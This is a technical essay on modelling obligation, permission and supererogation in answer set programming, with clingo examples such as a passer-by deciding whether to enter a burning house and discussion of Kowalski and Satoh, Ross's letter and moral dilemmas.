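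Risk causes a deeper problem for strict rankings. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with lexical priorities are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when it is uncertain whether a consideration applies. A rule against killing will hardly ever matter if it applies only when a death is certain, and it forbids almost everything if it applies to any chance of a death. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that can't drive to fetch coffee because driving might kill someone. A threshold between these extremes leads to paradox. An agent who ignores any risk of death below 1 in 500 is permitted to do a thousand things that each carry an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, although the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%.

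The simplest model of lexical priority, which makes a death infinitely bad, also fails to distinguish between different risks of death. Smith describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so the model rates all three drugs as equally bad. Smith takes a good solution from Chad Lee-Stronach, who puts lives and lesser harms such as headaches on separate scales. The doctor compares the expected loss of life first, which favours the third drug. Weak constraints work in the same way, since penalties are totalled separately at each priority level.

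Separate scales still let the tiniest difference in the risk of death outweigh any number of headaches. To avoid this, Lee-Stronach and Smith propose ignoring negligible risks. Smith accepts that this could destabilise the framework if "negligible" just meant "improbable", so he suggests defining a negligible risk by how abnormal the outcome would be.

Drechsler and Plump's program doesn't represent probabilities, but somebody still has to judge the danger before the comparison starts. Its top principle forbids only "substantial" danger to life, so somebody must decide which dangers are substantial. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a correct comparison can lead to the wrong act if the description of the situation is wrong.

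### Where the order comes from

The code doesn't justify the order of the principles, just as Ganascia's program doesn't justify the preference he added to it, and a Kantian could reverse the order. Drechsler and Plump don't present their order as a universal truth, and they say that formal methods can expose moral disagreements but can't settle them.

One could reply that weights also need justifying, as does a decision to leave the choice to a human operator. A ranking of general principles also has an advantage over Ganascia's single fact that a lie is better than a murder. That fact implies nothing about passwords, whereas a ranking commits the programmer to verdicts in cases she wasn't thinking about. For example, "truthfulness before privacy" implies that the receptionist should give the thief the records, and someone who finds that absurd has a reason to change the ranking.

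## A dangerous rescue: telling the obligatory from the merely permitted

Once a program has ranked its answer sets, one can try to read the agent's duties off the optimal ones. On the options reading, an act is obligatory if she does it in all of these sets, forbidden if she does it in none, and optional if she does it in only some. Kowalski and Satoh's *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* defines duty in nearly the same way. In that paper, p is obligatory if it is true in all the best models, and "forbidden" and "permitted" are defined as in standard deontic logic. The models come from *abductive logic programming*, in which a program searches for assumptions that make its goals true, but for present purposes they work like answer sets.

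The definition gives the right result for the mother with the sick child, who takes the child to hospital in the only optimal answer set and doesn't go to dinner. It gives the wrong result when the best act goes beyond the agent's duty.

### The passer-by

A passer-by sees a burning house with a man trapped upstairs. She can walk on, call the fire brigade, or go in and get him out, but she has time for only one of these. The brigade will come too late to save the man but in time to save the houses on either side. Going in will save him, but she may well die.

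```
1 {do(walk); do(call); do(enter)} 1.
:- do(walk).
dies :- not do(enter).
```

The strict constraint excludes walking on, which leaves the answer sets {do(call), dies} and {do(enter)}. Nothing ranks them yet, so both are optimal, and calling and entering are both optional. That seems right. Now the programmer adds the plausible view that it is worse if the man dies:

```
:~ dies. [1@1]
```

Calling has a penalty of 1 and entering has none, so {do(enter)} is the only optimal answer set.

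| Act | Verdict without the weak constraint | Verdict with it | What most people would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Call | optional | forbidden | permitted |
| Enter | optional | obligatory | supererogatory |

A heroic act has become a duty, and calling the fire brigade now has the same status as walking on.

Adding a penalty for the risk to the passer-by would not let the program represent entering as both optional and better than calling. Suppose the man's death has a penalty of 10 and the programmer adds `:~ do(enter). [w@1]` for the danger. If w is below 10, entering is still obligatory. If w is above 10, entering is forbidden, so she does wrong by saving him. Both acts are optional only if w is exactly 10, and then the program no longer represents entering as better.

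No other choice of weights and levels can make entering supererogatory. A supererogatory act is better than some other permitted act, but if only optimal acts are permitted, no permitted act is better than another. Putting the ban on walking at a higher level than the death doesn't change this, because the lower level still breaks the tie between calling and entering.

Kowalski and Satoh give a harmless example with the same structure. The task is to colour a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours, and it is desirable to use as few colours as possible. Their definition makes using the fewest colours obligatory, so a map with one more colour than necessary is forbidden even though it follows every instruction.

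An act utilitarian could accept the verdict on the passer-by, at least if the man's death outweighs the risk to her. The verdict is also correct on any moral view if the "ought" is instrumental. Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, count an act as obligatory if it is the best way to achieve a goal. If the goal is that the man survives, she ought to go in, just as someone who wants to evade arrest ought to do whatever will achieve that. But this "ought" doesn't imply that she does wrong if she stays outside. *A semantics for obligations* (2008) ties moral obligation to a relation of "morally better" between situations, but warns that a simple approach based on quality is not satisfactory, and the passer-by's case shows one reason why.

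### Finding what the optimal answer sets share

A solver doesn't need to list all the optimal answer sets to find their cautious consequences. It can work in three steps:

1. Find any answer set, then look for a cheaper one, and repeat until there is none. The last cost found is the lowest possible.
2. Exclude every answer set that costs more than this.
3. Take one of the remaining answer sets and treat all its atoms as candidates. Look for another that lacks at least one candidate, and remove from the list whatever it lacks. Repeat until no such answer set exists. The atoms still on the list are the cautious consequences.

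For brave consequences, the solver instead looks for answer sets that contain something new and adds it to the list.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose the solver finds {do(call), dies} first and {do(enter)} second. If it had started collecting candidates at once, it would have compared these two sets, found nothing in common, and missed that entering is in every optimal answer set. In clingo, the option `--opt-mode=optN` carries out the first two steps and `--enum-mode=cautious` the third, so the full command is:

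```
clingo rescue.lp --opt-mode=optN --enum-mode=cautious
```

Without `optN`, the result can depend on the order in which clingo happens to find the answer sets.

The same distinction is useful in diagnosis. *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization* considers programs that attach penalties to hypotheses, for example about which machines in a computer network are offline. It calls a hypothesis "relevant" if it belongs to some optimal solution and "necessary" if it belongs to all of them. Looking only at optimal solutions makes sense in diagnosis, where the goal is to find the best explanation, but the passer-by may be entitled to choose the second-best act.

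### Duties first, preferences second

One remedy is to determine which acts are permitted before ranking them. The passer-by's program encodes its only duty as a strict constraint and its only preference as a weak constraint, so the same file works for both stages. With `--opt-mode=ignore`, clingo ignores the weak constraint. The brave consequences then include do(call) and do(enter), and neither is a cautious consequence, so both acts are optional. A second run with `--opt-mode=optN` shows that entering is better than calling.

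Together, the two runs define an act as supererogatory if the first stage permits it and the second ranks it above another permitted act. Entering meets this condition, but calling doesn't, because no permitted act ranks below it. An obligatory act never meets it, because the first stage permits no alternative.

The optimum alone does not always identify every supererogatory act. Suppose the passer-by could also prop a ladder against the man's window, which would save him but leave him with burns. This is better than calling but worse than entering, so it is also supererogatory, though not optimal. To find it, the programmer has to compare the costs of all the permitted acts.

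If duties can conflict, they need weak constraints of their own, so ignoring every weak constraint would ignore the duties too. The programmer can instead keep duties and preferences in separate files. She first runs the duties alone to see which acts are permitted, then runs them again with the preferences added at a lower priority level. Since the preferences only break ties, the best acts in the second run are always among those the first run permits.

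This method doesn't decide what counts as a duty. If the fire is small and the passer-by could lead the man out without any risk, most people would say that she must. The programmer can add this to the first stage:

```
:- dies, not dangerous.
dangerous.
```

With the fact `dangerous.`, calling and entering both remain permissible. Without it, the constraint excludes calling, and entering becomes obligatory. But if the programmer forgets to record the danger, the program gives the passer-by a duty to risk her life. Writing `-dangerous` instead of `not dangerous` avoids this, because the duty then applies only if the program can derive that the rescue is safe. The same choice arises in McCarthy's railway crossing example. Under either encoding, someone has to decide how much danger excuses her.

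### Permissions that somebody has granted

The other remedy is to record the status of each act as an atom, as the medical program did with its verdicts. A rule creates the duty to rescue, and an exception cancels it:

```
ob(enter)  :- not -ob(enter).
-ob(enter) :- dangerous.
```

If these rules and the fact `dangerous.` replace the constraint `:- dies, not dangerous.`, the only optimal answer set still contains `do(enter)`, but it also contains `-ob(enter)`, which means she doesn't have to enter. Her duty no longer depends on which acts the optimal answer sets share.

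Logicians distinguish two kinds of permission. An act is *weakly* permitted if no norm forbids it, and *strongly* permitted if some norm explicitly allows it. According to Kowalski and Satoh, a ban added later removes a weak permission but conflicts with a strong one. Their own definition yields weak permissions, because it makes an act permitted whenever omitting it isn't obligatory.

In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) show that an action can be weakly permitted merely because two duties conflict. In *defeasible logic*, rules hold unless contrary evidence defeats them. Suppose one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If both apply and neither is stronger, the logic derives neither a duty to enter nor a duty to stay out, so entering and not entering are both weakly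 permitted. An ambulance driver in this situation has two conflicting duties, but the result is the same as if neither rule applied to her. A disjunctive duty to enter or not enter wouldn't help her either, because she would fulfil it whatever she did.

Strong permission needs its own kind of rule. Suppose drivers may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it, and the programmer encodes the sign as a duty to make a U-turn. If that duty outranks the ban, every driver who sees the sign *must* make a U-turn; if it doesn't, the program can derive at most a weak permission. Governatori and colleagues offer two better encodings. A *defeater* is a rule that can block the ban but can't establish a duty. A *permissive rule* derives the permission directly. Permissive rules attack bans but not each other, so a program can permit both an act and its omission, as an optional act requires.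 Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, also define an optional act as neither obligatory nor forbidden, but they translate permission into a strict constraint, which can't express both conditions together.

Kowalski and Satoh can also represent a strong permission, by ruling out the sanction for an act. In their version of the asparagus example, eating with one's fingers normally leads to a sanction. If the exception for asparagus is a duty, the guest uses her fingers in every best model that contains asparagus. If the exception only removes the sanction, there is one more best model, where she eats asparagus without using her fingers.

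Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, developed the logic that Soldà and colleagues later extended to reasoning about time. It can express both kinds of permission. Someone who wants to build a fence around her cottage could follow either of two rules, where `fb` means forbidden:

```
fence :- -fb(fence).
fence :- not fb(fence).
```

With the first rule, she builds only if building is explicitly permitted. With the second, she builds unless she knows of a ban, and withdraws that conclusion if she learns of one. Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* describes a tool that adds this logic to clingo, with atoms for "permitted", "omissible" (explicitly not obligatory) and "optional". In their example, a cottage by the sea is permitted to have a fence and has one. The tool lists the fence as a fact and as permitted, but not as an obligation, even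 though the fence is in the only answer set.

However, a programmer may explicitly permit the passer-by to call for help and forget that another constraint rules out calling. The two-stage method would reveal this mistake because calling would be in no answer set at the first stage, so a careful program needs both the explicit permission and the check.

### Facts that become duties

The definition based on optimal answer sets also applies to things that nobody chooses. If the programmer adds the fact `fire.`, the fire is in every optimal answer set and therefore counts as obligatory. So does the death of a second person whom nobody could have reached in time.

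Kowalski and Satoh meet this problem in a puzzle called the Good Samaritan. The goal is that if Smith has been robbed, Jones helps him, and models without a robbery are better than models with one. There are three models that satisfy the goal:

- Nobody robs Smith, and Jones doesn't help.
- Nobody robs Smith, and Jones helps anyway.
- Somebody robs Smith, and Jones helps.

The two models without a robbery are best, so robbing Smith is forbidden. If we learn that somebody has robbed him and add this as a fact, only the last model remains. It is now obligatory that Jones helps, which is right, but it is also obligatory that somebody robs Smith. They admit that this is unintuitive, but reply that nobody has to bring about what is already true. They conclude that we should ask how an agent can satisfy her goals rather than which obligations follow from them.

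That is good advice for a robot that only has to choose an act, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the passer-by may stay outside, because that depends on her obligations.

The definition works better if it applies only to acts, here the `do` atoms. But if the passer-by has already called the fire brigade and the programmer records this as the fact `do(call).`, calling is in every answer set and counts as obligatory. Kowalski and Satoh get the same result for Chisholm's Jones. Before anyone knows what he will do, he ought to go to his neighbours. Once the program includes the fact that he doesn't go, it implies that he ought not to. To judge an agent's past conduct, one has to remove her decision from the program and find out what she could have done instead.

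### Ross's letter

The definition can also count an act as optional just because no rule mentions it. Alf Ross's letter is the classic example of an unwanted conclusion about duty. In standard deontic logic, if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it, because "post or burn" follows from "post". This suggests that burning the letter would fulfil the duty.

Hatschka and colleagues add three lines to their common core:

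```
act(mail). act(burn).
:~ -O(mail). [1:2]
```

There are two optimal answer sets. In both, the agent has a duty to post the letter and does so. The only difference is that she also burns it in one of them. Neither set contains a duty to burn it, as Hatschka and colleagues wanted. But burning is in only one of the two sets, so it counts as optional.

The program doesn't include the fact that a burnt letter can't be posted. If we add `:- Do(mail), Do(burn).`, only the answer set without burning remains, and burning is now forbidden under the definition. But this answer set also contains `-F(burn)`, meaning that burning is not forbidden. The atom is correct in the sense that there is no separate rule against burning letters, but an agent who relied on it could burn the letter and breach her duty to post it.

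"Optional" is the right verdict for an irrelevant act, such as humming a tune, but such acts make the number of optimal answer sets misleading. With ten of these optional acts, the passer-by's program would have 1,024 optimal answer sets. Clingo can use `--project=show` to count answer sets that differ only in hidden atoms as one, but the programmer has to specify which acts matter.

Kowalski and Satoh have a good answer to Ross's original puzzle. "Post or burn" is true in the best model, so it is obligatory by their definition. But burning is not in any best model, so nobody can fulfil the duty by burning the letter. The puzzle comes from confusing fulfilling a duty with deriving one duty from another. By the same reasoning, a disjunctive duty offers a real choice when the disjunction holds in every optimal answer set and each alternative occurs in at least one. In the first version of the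 passer-by's program, "call or enter" meets both conditions.

### Conflict or free choice?

The definition makes joining and staying optional for Sartre's student, just as it makes tea and coffee optional for a guest. But when Kowalski and Satoh encode the student's two duties, every best model contains a sanction.

This suggests a test. Suppose a program derives `violated(D)` whenever the agent breaches duty D, and its weak constraints penalise only these breaches. All its optimal answer sets then have the same total penalty at each priority level.

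- If the cost is zero, no optimal answer set contains a breach. The agent fulfils all her duties whichever one she follows, so several optimal answer sets represent a free choice.
- If the cost is above zero, every answer set contains a breach, because one without a breach would be cheaper. Now take a duty that she breaches in one optimal answer set but not in another. The costs are equal, so the other set must contain a breach that the first one lacks. She can avoid either breach only by committing the other, and the ranking favours neither. That is an unresolved conflict.

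To represent a dilemma, several optimal answer sets must violate *different* duties, not just have equal violations. A solver can check this by listing the brave and cautious consequences of the form `violated(D)`. If a duty is violated in some optimal answer sets but not all, it is part of an unresolved conflict. If it is violated in all of them, either the agent can't fulfil it or a more important duty outweighs it.

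| Case | Optimal answer sets | Breaches | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | 2 | none | free choice |
| Sartre's student | 2 | staying in one, joining in the other | unresolved conflict |
| The sick child | 1 | the dinner promise | the ranking settles the conflict |
| A debtor with no money, who may walk home or take the bus | 2 | the debt, in both | a duty he can't fulfil and a separate free choice |

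The test depends on the condition that weak constraints penalise breaches and nothing else, and several of the programs discussed so far don't satisfy it. Because the common core of Hatschka and colleagues charges for every obligation, both optimal answer sets for Ross's letter have a cost of 1, although the agent fulfils her only duty in each. Judged by cost alone, the letter looks like a moral conflict. One can ignore level 1, but an outweighed duty still leaves no `violated` atom. The programmer has to add one for each duty, such as `violated(meet) :- -O(meet).`

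Preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose the door of the burning house is locked and the passer-by can call from either of two telephones. The `violated` atoms correctly show that she breaches no duty in either optimal answer set, but the man dies in both and both have a penalty of 1, which wrongly suggests a breach.

The test makes the opposite error if the program has no weak constraints. The default rules for Sartre's student had two answer sets and no costs, so it would report a free choice. It would also report a conflict in the trolley program that has no option to do nothing.

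A harder problem is that people may disagree about what counts as a breach. Governatori and colleagues describe a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else pay 10%. She misses the deadline, doesn't pay the 5%, and then pays the full amount with 10%. If the contract is written as three separate rules, she has violated two. They think she should still count as legally compliant, so they write the contract as a single rule that lists the alternatives in order of preference, and she hasn't violated that rule. So the same conduct passes or fails the test depending on whether the programmer treats the interest as a penalty or as a price for paying late.

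The test's result also depends on default assumptions about permission. Cabalar and colleagues let a programmer assume that anything not explicitly permitted is forbidden. If the passer-by's program used this assumption and listed no permissions, calling and entering would both be forbidden. She would then violate a different prohibition in each answer set, and the test would indicate a conflict between duties that nobody had imposed.

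### Conflicts that remain inside the answer set

Cabalar and colleagues build a version of this test into their logic, with a weaker form of the ban on conflicting obligations:

```
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

Here `h(P)` means that P is actually the case, so the constraint no longer applies once the agent has broken one of the two norms.

The student's two duties each make the other act forbidden, so there is no answer set until the program specifies what he does. If the programmer adds a choice rule for the student's decision and derives `-h` for the act he doesn't do, there are two answer sets, each with a violated duty. On the dilemma reading, only the first program represents a dilemma, although the student's duties are the same in both.

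Cabalar and Moar's tool has a `--weak` option to help find the norms behind a missing answer set. The option turns the constraint that removed the answer set into a weak one, which keeps the answer set and adds an atom naming whatever is both obligatory and forbidden. A free choice has no such atom and no penalty, so users can tell it from a dilemma.

Even here the number of answer sets is misleading. The tool treats a ban on joining as a duty not to join, and a duty to join as a ban on not joining. If joining is both obligatory and forbidden, then so is not joining. Cabalar and Moar print a rule that names joining or not joining only if it hasn't named the other, which is an even loop. A single conflict therefore produces two optimal answer sets, one naming the act and one naming its omission. The student has one conflict over joining and another over staying, so there are four optimal answer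 sets, and none of them has him joining or staying.
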